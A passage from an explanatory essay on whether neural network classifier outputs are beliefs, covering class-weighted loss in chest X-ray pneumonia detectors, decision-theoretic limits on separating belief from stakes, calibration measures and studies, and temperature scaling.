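### The 2022 test on chest X-rays

Caplin and colleagues tested this on ChestX-ray14, a dataset of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays with computer-generated labels for fourteen diseases. Only 1.27% of the images are labeled with pneumonia. The researchers closely followed the design of an influential 2017 pneumonia detector, which used a 121-layer convolutional network to analyze images by combining small local patterns.

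They trained networks with three losses, in which pneumonia's share of the total weight was 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99. A share of 0.5 weights both classes equally, while 0.99 roughly offsets the rarity of pneumonia and is close to what the developers of the original detector used. Because a single training run depends partly on chance, they trained 400 models for each weight. Each X-ray's final score was the average output of 80 models that had it in their test data.

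They then sorted the X-rays by score into ten equal groups and compared each group's average score with its pneumonia rate. The scores matched the rates with a share of 0.5, were too high with 0.9, and were higher still with 0.99. In all three cases, the results were close to the curve the formula predicts, and applying the inverse formula brought the scores back into line with the rates.

The distortion can be large. A share of 0.99 multiplies the odds by 99, so for an X-ray with the average risk of 1.27%, the formula gives an output of about 0.56. A reader who took that output as the probability of pneumonia would think the patient more likely than not to have it.

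These results are good evidence that the training loss shaped the outputs in the way the decision reading predicts. The formula has no free parameters once the weight is set, so the scores could easily have missed the curve. However, the evidence is a visual comparison of ten points per weight, and those points cover a narrow range. The dataset has so few pneumonia labels that no tenth of it can have a pneumonia rate above 12.7%, so the comparison can't show whether the formula holds for groups of X-rays in which a quarter of the patients are ill.

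The scores were also averaged over many models, and such averages tend to be less overconfident than single models. Caplin and colleagues think this probably explains why their corrected scores matched the data even though other researchers had found networks of this kind to be overconfident. A hospital that runs a single network can't assume that the formula will work as well. The test also covered only one type of classifier, whose design dates from 2016.

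Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, tried shares of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 and again found the scores very close to loss-calibrated. But they also found that the weights changed both what the networks learned and how the scores reflected it.

### How little the theorem requires

Loss-calibration is less demanding than the theorem makes it sound. The proof can use the score itself as the signal, so it doesn't matter how the network got from the image to the score. If 10% of X-rays show pneumonia, a network that outputs 0.10 for every X-ray is loss-calibrated under ordinary cross-entropy, since no other constant would have a lower expected loss. The theorem represents this network as a Bayesian who receives the same useless signal every time. If the loss weights pneumonia 9 to 1, a network that always outputs 0.50 is also loss-calibrated.

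A network can also pass while giving every patient the wrong probability. Suppose it can't tell apart two equally common kinds of image, with pneumonia posteriors of 0.40 and 0.10. If it gives both kinds 0.25, its outputs match the overall frequency, and no relabelling of that score would help. But 0.25 is too low for half the patients and too high for the others. The inverse formula can't correct this because it recovers the probability of pneumonia given the score, which may differ from the probability given the image.

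In their 2025 paper, Caplin and colleagues explain that the test covers only wholesale replacements of one score by another because scores and labels alone don't reveal which finer distinctions the network could have made between images that received the same score. They also note that a developer can easily repair a network that fails the test by adding a line of code that replaces each bad score with a better one. This repair doesn't change how the network processes images, so passing the test is weak evidence that the network contains anything like a belief.

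The researchers also offer only an "as if" description, and whether a real belief requires more is a separate question. Their result does rule out one defect: scores that a fixed relabelling would improve. Some networks have this defect, such as overconfident ones trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

Caplin and colleagues mention that their analysis can be extended to take account of the characteristics of each image, which would make the test stricter. A researcher could look separately at the X-rays with the faint shadow. The constant network gives all of them 0.10, but 25% of them show pneumonia, so it would now fail. The network that gives 0.25 to two different kinds of image would also fail, as long as the researcher knew which feature to sort by.

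### Probability and stakes in human choices

Decision theorists ran into a similar problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their choices. In the standard theory, a person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much she values an outcome. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who developed the theory in the twentieth century, hoped to work backwards from a person's choices, such as the bets she accepts, to the probabilities she assigns to events.

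Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why the inference fails. To find the expected utility of an option, we multiply the probability of each state of the world by the utility of the outcome in that state and add up the products. Let p(s) be the person's probability for state s and u her utility for the outcome. For any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero,

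p(s) × u = q(s) × (p(s) / q(s)) × u

We can therefore replace her probabilities p with q if we also multiply her utilities in each state s by p(s) / q(s). Every option keeps the same expected utility, so she makes the same choices. If the value of an outcome may depend on the state in which it occurs (economists call this state-dependent utility), her choices determine only the product of probability and stakes.

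Suppose the doctor thinks that 10% of X-rays show pneumonia and that a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms. A colleague thinks that half of all X-rays show pneumonia and that the two errors are equally bad. They agree about how much each image raises or lowers the odds. For every patient, the colleague's odds of pneumonia are nine times as high as the doctor's, but so are the odds he requires before he treats. They therefore treat the same patients, and someone who watched them for years could not tell from their decisions which of them had the right base rate.

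Bets would solve the problem if money were worth the same whether or not the patient is ill, but that is an assumption about utility. Baccelli illustrates this with an example involving two currencies, say dollars and euros, based on work by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane from 1990. If a woman doesn't mind whether she wins a dollar if some event happens or a dollar if it doesn't, we would normally conclude that she gives the event a probability of 1/2.

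Now suppose that a dollar will be worth one euro if the event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. She should then be indifferent between two euros if the event happens and one euro if it doesn't, because each prize is worth two dollars if she wins it. An observer who assumes that a euro has the same value to her in both states will conclude that her probability for the event is 1/3. Her choices are consistent in both currencies, so they don't show which currency, if either, has a constant value for her.

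*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that Savage's theory yields a unique probability only by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state. Savage's axioms don't imply this assumption, and no choice could confirm or refute it.

*Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler, 1991) describes a similar result that the statistician Herman Rubin got in 1987 from weaker axioms. Rubin's rational chooser maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with one utility function for each state. The weights need not be probabilities, because each state's utility function has its own scale, which we can stretch without changing any choice made within that state. If we stretch the utility in state i by a factor a(i), the weight on that state becomes p(i) × a(i). Rubin compared this to decisions made by a group whose members have no common unit for measuring their preferences. His weights have the same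 form as the products in class-weighted cross-entropy, where a probability is multiplied by a factor for the stakes.

Separating belief from loss requires information beyond ordinary choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) also uses the person's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. For example, we could ask the doctor whether she would treat a patient if she knew his chance of pneumonia was exactly 10%. We could learn about the losses she assigns to each outcome from her answers to such questions, because each question fixes the probability. We could then use those losses to work out her beliefs about real patients, as long as her hypothetical and actual preferences were consistent. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that the 1983 system doesn't guarantee a unique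 answer, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical distribution, but finds that a related set of axioms does guarantee one.

Baccelli discusses other ways to tell belief and loss apart, but they don't transfer easily to classifiers. One applies when the decision maker can influence which state occurs, and a classifier can't influence whether the patient already has pneumonia. Another is to ask people directly what they believe. A softmax output is the closest thing a classifier has to an answer, but we are still trying to find out whether it expresses a belief. Baccelli himself argues that choices can reveal more about beliefs when people depart from expected utility in certain ways. This helps little with a network trained to minimise an expected loss.

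### A cat classifier and a known loss

The same problem arises if we try to work out what a classifier "wants", meaning the aim that best explains its labels. Its answers depend on both its aim and its beliefs, and we see only the answers. If a network answers yes to photographs of cats and no to everything else, we might say that it wants to answer yes to cats and believes that these photographs show cats. If a network answers no to a photograph of a cat, it could be a cat classifier that has mistaken the animal for something else, or a dog classifier that has correctly found no dog.

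We could show the network a sharper photograph of the same animal. Better evidence should correct a mistaken belief but leave an aim unchanged, so a switch to yes would suggest that the network is a cat classifier. This test works if the network's mistakes are random, but not if they are systematic. A cat classifier that always misreads hairless cats would keep answering no however sharp the picture, just as a dog classifier would. In its extreme form, the argument is that any pattern of answers is compatible with any aim, given strange enough beliefs about how the answers serve it, so no test of behaviour alone could separate aims from beliefs.

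We don't have to infer a classifier's loss from its behaviour, because it is written in the code. Caplin and colleagues (2025) present this as a main advantage of studying machines. A researcher must infer a person's utility and can influence it only indirectly, but she can read a network's loss and change it at will. The output of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, fixes only the product of the weight and the posterior odds. If the code gives the weight as nine, we can divide by it to get posterior odds of 1 to 3, which is a probability of 0.25. For the cat classifier, we can check which photographs were labelled "yes" in the training data. Researchers can also retrain a network with a different loss and see how its outputs change, as in the X-ray experiments.

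This reply removes most of the sceptical worry about ordinary classifiers, but knowing the loss is not enough without knowing the training data. Someone who read only the code for the network trained on resampled X-rays would see plain cross-entropy and take the network's 0.75 for the posterior in the original population. A developer could also get the same outputs without deciding to favour one class, if she gathered her images from an intensive care unit where half the patients had pneumonia.

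The reply also assumes that training succeeded, but a network can fail to minimise the loss specified in the code. Suppose the record shows that a developer used ordinary cross-entropy on X-rays from the original population, with no class weights or resampling, yet only 25% of the held-out images scored 0.75 show pneumonia. We could equally describe this network as having a mistaken belief of 0.75 and reporting it faithfully, or as having a correct belief of 0.25 and reporting it as though missed cases counted nine times as much, even though nobody wrote such a weight.

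Caplin and colleagues ask whether to model overconfident networks as biased in how they update beliefs or as following a distorted version of their loss. Both descriptions fit the outputs and labels equally well, so knowing the loss lets us separate belief from loss only when the network's outputs are loss-calibrated to it. For ordinary cross-entropy, this means the outputs must match observed frequencies, which researchers can measure.

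## Calibration, and how far trained networks have it

If a network is calibrated, 70% of the X-rays that it scores 0.70 for pneumonia show pneumonia. A network that outputs the posterior is always calibrated, so a miscalibrated network can't be outputting the posterior. Many trained networks are miscalibrated, some because their outputs are too close to 0 and 1, and others because their outputs are not close enough.

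### Which outputs have to match

Silva Filho and colleagues define three calibration conditions, which differ in how they group inputs before comparing outputs with frequencies. Top-class calibration uses only the largest output, which researchers call the network's confidence. Of the inputs with confidence 0.90, 90% must belong to the class with the largest output. Classwise calibration considers each class separately. Of the inputs with an output of 0.30 for pneumonia, 30% must show pneumonia, whatever their other outputs are. Whole-vector calibration groups inputs with identical lists of outputs, and each class's frequency in the group must match the output for that class.

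Top-class calibration can hold when whole-vector calibration fails. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.90 for pneumonia on 100 X-rays, 80 of which show it, and 0.90 for no pneumonia on another 100, none of which show it. Its top answer is right for 180 of the 200, or 90%, which matches its confidence. But a doctor who reads the pneumonia output gets the wrong risk for every patient, because the true risk is 80% where the output is 0.90 and zero where it is 0.10. This is a counterexample to Silva Filho and colleagues' claim that the three conditions are equivalent for two classes, if top-class calibration pools all inputs with the same confidence, whichever class came top.

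Classwise calibration doesn't guarantee top-class calibration either. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a three-class example in which the outputs for each class match its frequencies, yet of the 20 inputs whose largest output is 0.40, only 7, or 35%, belong to the class with that output. This can happen because classwise calibration averages over all inputs that give a class 0.40, whether or not 0.40 is their largest output. Rahimi, Mensink and colleagues (2020) prove in *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* that whole-vector calibration, the strongest of the three, implies the other two.

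### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The usual way to check calibration comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. Of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, 8 were followed by rain, or 53%. A reliability diagram plots such a table. For a classifier, the researcher sorts test inputs into bins by confidence, then plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. On the diagonal, the two are equal. The network is overconfident in bins that fall below the diagonal and underconfident in bins that fall above it.

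Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum of (share of inputs in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence| over all bins

Here is an invented example with 1,000 X-rays and three bins.

| Confidence | X-rays | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
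| 0.90 to 1.00 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.07, or 7%. Most of the studies below report this number, but it has several faults.

The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. If the accuracy in the lowest bin were 0.65 instead of 0.55, the network would be underconfident there, and the ECE would still be 0.07. *V-ECE* (2026) gives a way to estimate overconfidence and underconfidence separately. In this altered example, overconfidence would be 0.06 and underconfidence 0.01.

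Binning also distorts the measurement. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. If half the images in a bin have confidence 0.75 and the other half 0.85, and the network is right about 80% of each, the bin shows no gap although every output is off by 0.05. In small bins, chance alone produces gaps. With 25 images in a bin and a true accuracy of 0.80, even a perfectly calibrated network would have a gap of about 0.06 on average.

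Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) show in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that these distortions can reverse a conclusion about which networks are better calibrated. The chance gaps tend to be smaller for more accurate networks. In one family of networks they compared, the more accurate ones had lower or higher ECE depending on the number of bins.

Even without bins, a tiny change in a network's outputs can make its calibration error jump. Suppose half the patients are ill and a network gives everyone a 0.500 probability of illness, which is calibrated. If it instead gives 0.501 to every ill patient and 0.499 to every healthy one, all the patients with the first score are ill and all those with the second are healthy. The error rises from 0 to 0.499, although no output has moved by more than 0.001. Researchers can avoid these problems by reporting cross-entropy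 or squared error on test data, but those losses reflect both calibration and how well the network separates the classes.

### Calibrated but not the posterior

The network that gives every X-ray 0.10 is calibrated in all three senses, even though the patient with the faint shadow has a posterior of 0.25. Calibration requires only that the outputs be right on average among inputs with the same score.

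Grouping loss is the part of the expected loss that comes from giving the same score to inputs with different posteriors. For squared error, it equals the variance of the posteriors among inputs that share a score. For example, if a network gives 0.25 to two equally common kinds of image with posteriors of 0.40 and 0.10, each posterior is 0.15 away from the score, so the grouping loss is 0.15², or 0.0225. The network's expected squared error is 0.1875. Giving every image its posterior would remove the grouping loss and reduce the error to 0.165. None of the error comes from miscalibration, because the average posterior is also 0.25.

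In general, for a proper loss,

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Silva Filho and colleagues work through a dataset of ten inputs and three classes with known posteriors. The squared error, summed over the classes, is 0.71. Of this, 0.19 comes from miscalibration, 0.45 is irreducible, and the remaining 0.07 is grouping loss.

Grouping loss can lead to wrong treatment. If a missed case is as bad as four false alarms, the doctor should treat when the probability is above 0.20. A network that gives both kinds of image 0.25 would lead her to treat everyone, including the half whose risk is only 0.10. Treating everyone is the best she can do if she knows only the score, because 0.25 is then the correct probability. A reliability diagram wouldn't reveal the problem, because it shows only the average outcome for inputs with the same score.

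### Measurements up to 2021

A 2005 study found that neural networks were well calibrated on tasks with two classes. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the much larger networks in use by then were not. They compared LeNet, an early 5-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet. Both are convolutional networks, like the pneumonia detector described earlier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, two large networks had ECEs of 5.5% and 6.3%.

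Across the image and text datasets, the expected calibration error (ECE) was typically between 4% and 10%. It fell below 1% on only two, one of house numbers and one of news articles. The networks misclassified only 2% to 3% of the examples in those two datasets, which left little room for a gap between confidence and accuracy.

Guo and colleagues then varied the design of their networks to look for causes. ECE rose when they added layers, widened them, or used batch normalization, a technique that rescales values inside a network to make training easier. ECE fell as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, even beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. They stress that these are associations and don't claim to have shown causes. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) supports the main finding with formal statistical tests, which rejected calibration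 for every network it examined on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten categories.

Calibration had seemed to worsen as networks became larger and more accurate, but Minderer and colleagues found that this trend had not continued. They compared 180 image models from 16 families, and some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, including the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images, but they were usually better calibrated on corrupted ones.

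To find out why the families differed, Minderer and colleagues took one family of convolutional networks and varied the number of pretraining images from 1.3 million to 300 million. After a correction for average confidence, one such network had calibration errors of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 at the three dataset sizes. The amount of data therefore explained little of the difference, and they suspected that the architecture mattered more.

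They also tested how much calibration matters in practice. One of their networks had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than another's, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. In the test, uncertain images could be left unclassified for a fixed penalty, as when a doctor reviews them instead. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless more than about 70% of the images were left unclassified. A difference in calibration this small may therefore matter less than a large difference in accuracy.

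### Measurements in 2025 and 2026

More recent results don't continue the trend Minderer and colleagues described. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six networks on ImageNet and found that the three newest designs were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094. An older ViT classified 81.8% correctly but had a lower ECE of 0.038.

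The newer networks' calibration improved when the images became harder. On a second set of photographs, collected in the same way as ImageNet but later, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Unfamiliar images usually raise confidence relative to accuracy, which adds to the error of an overconfident network but partly cancels the error of an underconfident one. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that the newer networks detected that the images were harder.

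Hekler and colleagues did not investigate why the newer networks are underconfident, but they mention architecture, the scale of the training data, and training techniques that discourage extreme outputs as possible causes. Label smoothing, a common technique of this kind, would make a network underconfident. It keeps, for example, 90% of the label on the correct class and spreads the other 10% evenly over all the classes. With 1,000 classes, the output that minimizes the loss for an image whose class is certain would be about 0.90 for that class. With two classes, the corresponding output for the X-ray with the faint shadow would be 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.275. A network trained this way could minimize its loss perfectly and still be miscalibrated, because smoothing the labels changed the target.

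Results from web photographs may not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues also adapted four kinds of network to medical datasets, including 5,586 chest X-rays of children, which the networks classified as showing pneumonia or not. Convolutional networks of any generation were better calibrated than transformers on all four medical datasets. When they corrupted images of skin lesions, calibration got worse as accuracy fell, even for the newer designs. They concluded that the newer networks were robust on ImageNet because of their training, especially the many similar images in it, rather than their architecture.

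Three papers from 2026 report overconfidence in other settings. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) studies a text classifier trained on examples labelled by a large language model. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 points with 5% of the training data and by 6.6 points with all of it, even after the training software had applied a correction for this. The ECE ranged from 4.1% to 9.6% with no steady trend, and it varied about as much between repeated runs as between data sizes.

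*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests classifiers of satellite images on pictures degraded by cloud, noise or blur. Almost every model was overconfident, and became more so as the images got worse. The confidence of models pretrained on satellite data barely changed. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tests classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of familiar classes, such as an orchid shown to a network that learned "flower" from roses and tulips. In one experiment, accuracy was 34.8 points lower on unfamiliar kinds than on familiar ones, but confidence was only 7.2 points lower. In another, pretraining on ImageNet reduced the gap between the two drops from 19.2 to 12.8 points.

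How recent or accurate a network is therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well calibrated it is. The underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues found is specific to familiar web photographs and to networks trained on very large amounts of similar data. A hospital's classifier usually has far less training data, and the hospital's patients may differ from those in the training set, so the classifier may well be overconfident. The hospital has to measure calibration on its own X-rays.

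### How confidence grows after accuracy stops

Minimizing cross-entropy can produce overconfidence, even though cross-entropy is lowest at the posterior. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can lower the training loss further mainly by raising its confidence in the answers it already gives.

With two classes, let g be the correct class's logit minus the other logit. The loss on that example is ln(1 + e^(−g)), which falls as g grows, from 0.127 at g = 2 to 0.018 at g = 4 and 0.0003 at g = 8, but never reaches zero. If the network classifies every training example correctly, doubling all the logits lowers the loss on every example without changing any predicted label. Doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite set of logits minimizes the loss.

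The growth slows down. In the simplest case, where training adjusts one gap g in small steps, each step adds an amount roughly proportional to e^(−g). The gap then grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the training time adds about 0.7 to it.

Suppose a network has classified all its training X-rays correctly, each with confidence 0.90. It also gives each new X-ray a confidence of 0.90 and classifies 90% of them correctly, so it is calibrated. The table shows what happens if further training doubles its logits.

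| | Before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| Accuracy on new X-rays | 90% | 90% |
| Average loss on training X-rays | 0.105 | 0.012 |
| Average loss on new X-rays | 0.325 | 0.452 |

The training loss falls by almost nine-tenths, while the loss on new X-rays rises by more than a third. The optimizer uses only the training loss, so the rising loss on new X-rays doesn't stop it.

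Guo and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a real network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the network's cross-entropy on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping earlier would have given better probabilities but less accurate labels. Rahimi and colleagues also note that networks are often well calibrated on their training data and poorly calibrated on test data.

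The logits can't grow in this way if the network has to treat similar images alike, because some of the training X-rays with the faint shadow would always be misclassified. Doubling the logits further would eventually raise the loss on those images more than it lowered it on the others. The problem arises when the network is flexible enough to separate the ill patients from the healthy ones by incidental details, such as marks on the film.

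A classifier can be overconfident even without extra flexibility. A very simple one might store a single number for each kind of shadow, learned from four X-rays of that kind. Training loss is lowest when each number equals the fraction of those four patients who were ill. If the true pneumonia rate is 25% for every kind, then by chance none of the four patients is ill for about 32% of the kinds, and the classifier outputs 0 for those. For about another 5%, three or four are ill, and it outputs 0.75 or 1. These outputs are overconfident because 25% of new patients are ill whatever the classifier outputs.

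This classifier has four times as many examples as parameters, so it can't fit every label, but it is still overconfident because it fits chance patterns in a small sample that don't hold in the population. With 100 X-rays of each kind, its outputs would typically be within about 0.04 of the true rate.

### When minimizing a proper loss gives calibration

More data would fix that classifier, but even unlimited data doesn't ensure calibration if the classifier can't represent the posterior. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression. Each input is a single number. The two classes are equally common, with the first spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the second between −1 and 3. The posterior for the second class is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1.

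Logistic regression can't reproduce these two steps because it always gives a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest expected cross-entropy rises from about 0.19 at −1 to about 0.81 at 1. Inputs scored 0.75 belong to the second class only half the time, so the classifier is overconfident about them. It is underconfident about inputs scored 0.90, which always belong to that class. Logistic regression could also output 0.5 for every input, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the expected loss would be 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the miscalibrated curve. Minimizing the loss produces the miscalibrated curve here because separating the classes lowers the loss more than miscalibration raises it.

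According to Błasiok and colleagues, a model is calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs lowers the expected loss. An adjustment is a rule that replaces each score with another, using only the score itself. In the example above, the loss would fall to 0.35 if every score between 0.19 and 0.81 were changed to 0.5, every lower score to 0 and every higher one to 1.

If the condition covers all possible adjustments, it is loss-calibration, which is the same as calibration when the loss is strictly proper. In an earlier version of this result, Rahimi and colleagues proved that a network is calibrated if no function of its logits can improve its cross-entropy. Two networks with different loss values can therefore both be calibrated, although at most one of them can have the lowest possible loss.

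Błasiok and colleagues make this result more practical by allowing only gradual adjustments, which treat similar scores similarly. They define the post-processing gap as the largest reduction in squared error that such an adjustment could achieve. They compare it with smooth calibration error, a measure that avoids the jumps in ECE. It is the largest average value of (label − output) × a(output), where a is any gradual function with values between −1 and 1. They prove that

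(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

Suppose a network outputs 0.35 for "ill" on every patient, and 25% of them are ill. Its smooth calibration error is 0.10, and lowering every output to 0.25 reduces the squared error by 0.01, which is 0.10². In general, the square of the smooth calibration error is at most the largest reduction in squared error that a gradual adjustment of the outputs can achieve. So if no such adjustment could reduce the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for cross-entropy, with adjustments to the logits instead of the outputs.

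This may explain why some deep networks are calibrated even though they are far from the posterior. A few extra layers at the end of a network can compute a gradual adjustment. If such an adjustment would lower the loss noticeably, further training could probably find it, or a developer could add a layer and train again. Logistic regression has no such layers. Błasiok and colleagues present this explanation as informal because nobody has proved that the usual training methods find these improvements.

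The condition concerns the expected loss, not the training loss, and Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain the history. The networks that Guo and colleagues studied fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Later networks learned from so much data that the two losses were close, and improving one usually improved the other.

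The explanation fits the results from 2017 and 2021 well, but it fits the underconfident networks of 2025 less easily. Hekler and colleagues reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 by rescaling all its logits by one number, so a very simple improvement was still available after training. A changed training target, as in label smoothing, could explain this. The network might then satisfy the condition for the loss it was trained on, but not for ordinary cross-entropy.

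*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) addresses part of the grouping loss problem. A network is multicalibrated if its outputs match frequencies within many subgroups as well as overall. The subgroups in this paper are all those that a smaller network could pick out. Suppose one subgroup is the X-rays with the faint shadow, and the main network's outputs for them are too low. Attaching the smaller network to the main one gives a larger network that can correct those outputs and so has a lower loss.

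Squared error can't fall below zero, so such additions can greatly reduce the lowest achievable error at only a limited number of network sizes. At every other size, a network with nearly the lowest loss possible for its size must already be close to multicalibrated. The theorem doesn't require the network's output to be near the posterior. However, it assumes that training finds one of the best networks of a given size, and the paper warns against concluding that ordinary training automatically gives multicalibration.

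### A false belief or no belief

If a network's confidence is 0.988 on X-rays that it classifies correctly 90% of the time, its output isn't the posterior. It could still be a belief, because overconfident people have beliefs too, though false ones. The error is understandable because the network classified every training image correctly, and its confidence on new images is closer to that accuracy than to its accuracy on new patients.

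Someone who denies that the output is a belief can cite the example of the doubled logits. Confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.988 because training ran longer, without any new evidence about any patient. The order of the X-rays and every label stayed the same. On this view, only the order of the outputs reflects evidence, so the outputs are scores.

Each description fits some networks. In the three-bin example, accuracy rises from 55% to 70% to 90% as confidence rises, so the output carries information about the chance of being right, although it overstates that chance. Such an output can reasonably be called a distorted estimate, and so a false belief in the limited sense that the belief reading requires. This description fits much less well when confidence hardly changes as evidence disappears, as happened with the satellite models when cloud covered the picture. The same network can behave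 in the first way on familiar inputs and in the second on unfamiliar ones.

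## What temperature scaling corrects and what it leaves

Temperature scaling may be enough to correct a network that is overconfident but still ranks its inputs well. It divides all the network's logits by one number, T, which the developer fits on labelled examples that the network did not train on. This can turn a misleading output into an accurate probability without changing any predicted label. It also leaves the network's weights unchanged, which raises the question of where the accurate probability came from.

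### The procedure

The developer first freezes the network's weights. She then runs the network on held-out labelled inputs and records the logits. For a given T, the scaled output for class j is

exp(z(j) / T) / (sum of exp(z(k) / T) over all classes k)

To apply temperature scaling, a practitioner finds the temperature T that gives the softmax outputs the lowest average cross-entropy on the held-out labels. She then divides the logits of every new input by that T before applying softmax.

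A T of 1 changes nothing. A larger T brings the outputs closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart, which is what an underconfident network needs. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that for any single input, raising T never lowers the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. They also show that the developer can apply temperature scaling without the logits, by raising each softmax output to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. With two classes, this means raising the odds to the power 1/T.

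T is easy to find because the average cross-entropy is a convex function of 1/T, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. At that minimum, the loss on the held-out labels equals the loss we would expect if the scaled outputs were the true probabilities. Suppose a network gives 0.10 for pneumonia to 1,000 held-out X-rays, of which 250 show it. The average loss is 0.655, but we would expect 0.325 if 0.10 were the true probability. With T = 2, the output becomes 0.25, and both the actual and the expected loss are 0.562.

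The search fails if the network classifies every held-out example correctly. A smaller T then always lowers the loss, so the best T is zero and every output becomes 0 or 1. This can happen by chance in a small sample. A network that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of classifying 20 held-out X-rays without a mistake, and scaling would then make its overconfidence worse. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not allowing T to fall below 1. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) mix a small share of the uniform distribution into the scaled output, 1/(N + 1) for N held-out examples. With two classes and 100 examples, this keeps every output below about 0.995.

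### Before and after

The statistician David Cox used the same adjustment in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. The forecasts varied too much if the best T was above 1 and too little if it was below 1. Guo and colleagues brought the method to neural networks in 2017, and the table gives some of their expected calibration errors. The last column gives the errors for isotonic regression, a more flexible method that replaces each output using whatever rising curve best fits the held-out labels.

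| Dataset | Network | Before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% | 4.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% | 2.35% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% | 4.77% |
| 20 News (articles by topic) | Averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% | 5.52% |
| Film reviews, two classes | TreeLSTM | 6.63% | 1.84% | 1.65% |
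| Reuters (articles by topic) | Averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.15% |

Temperature scaling helped everywhere except on Reuters, where the network was already well calibrated. More recent measurements look similar. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that scaling cut the calibration error of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 4.16% to 1.14%. The same network trained with the paper's own method was already well calibrated, and its error went from 0.65% to 0.68% after scaling.

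### The same label but a different treatment

Scaling can't change which class has the largest output. If z(j) is greater than z(k), then z(j)/T is greater than z(k)/T, because T is positive. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the classes keep the same ranking and the network's accuracy doesn't change.

Temperature scaling can still change the doctor's decision. Suppose an overconfident network makes the gap between the two logits twice as large as it should be for every X-ray. For the X-ray with the faint shadow, the true odds of pneumonia are 1 to 3, but the network's odds are 1 to 9, so its output for pneumonia is 0.10. Dividing the logits by 2 takes the square root of the odds, which restores them to 1 to 3 and raises the output to 0.25.

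If a missed case is as bad as five false alarms, the doctor should treat when the probability of pneumonia is above 1/6, or about 0.17. She would send the patient home with the unscaled output of 0.10 but treat him with the scaled output of 0.25. At the true probability of 0.25, the expected loss is equivalent to 0.75 false alarms if she treats him and 1.25 if she sends him home, so the scaled output leads her to the better choice. "No pneumonia" is the top class both times, so the network's accuracy would not show this difference.

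With two classes, scaling also keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, but with three it can change the order. Suppose a network scores patients for pneumonia, another lung disease and no disease. It gives one patient 0.64, 0.35 and 0.01, and another 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17, so it ranks the second slightly higher for pneumonia. After scaling with T = 2, the first patient has 0.54 for pneumonia and the second 0.50. Berta and colleagues note that scaling can change a multi-class network's score on a standard measure of ranking, but not its accuracy.

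### Errors that one number can't repair

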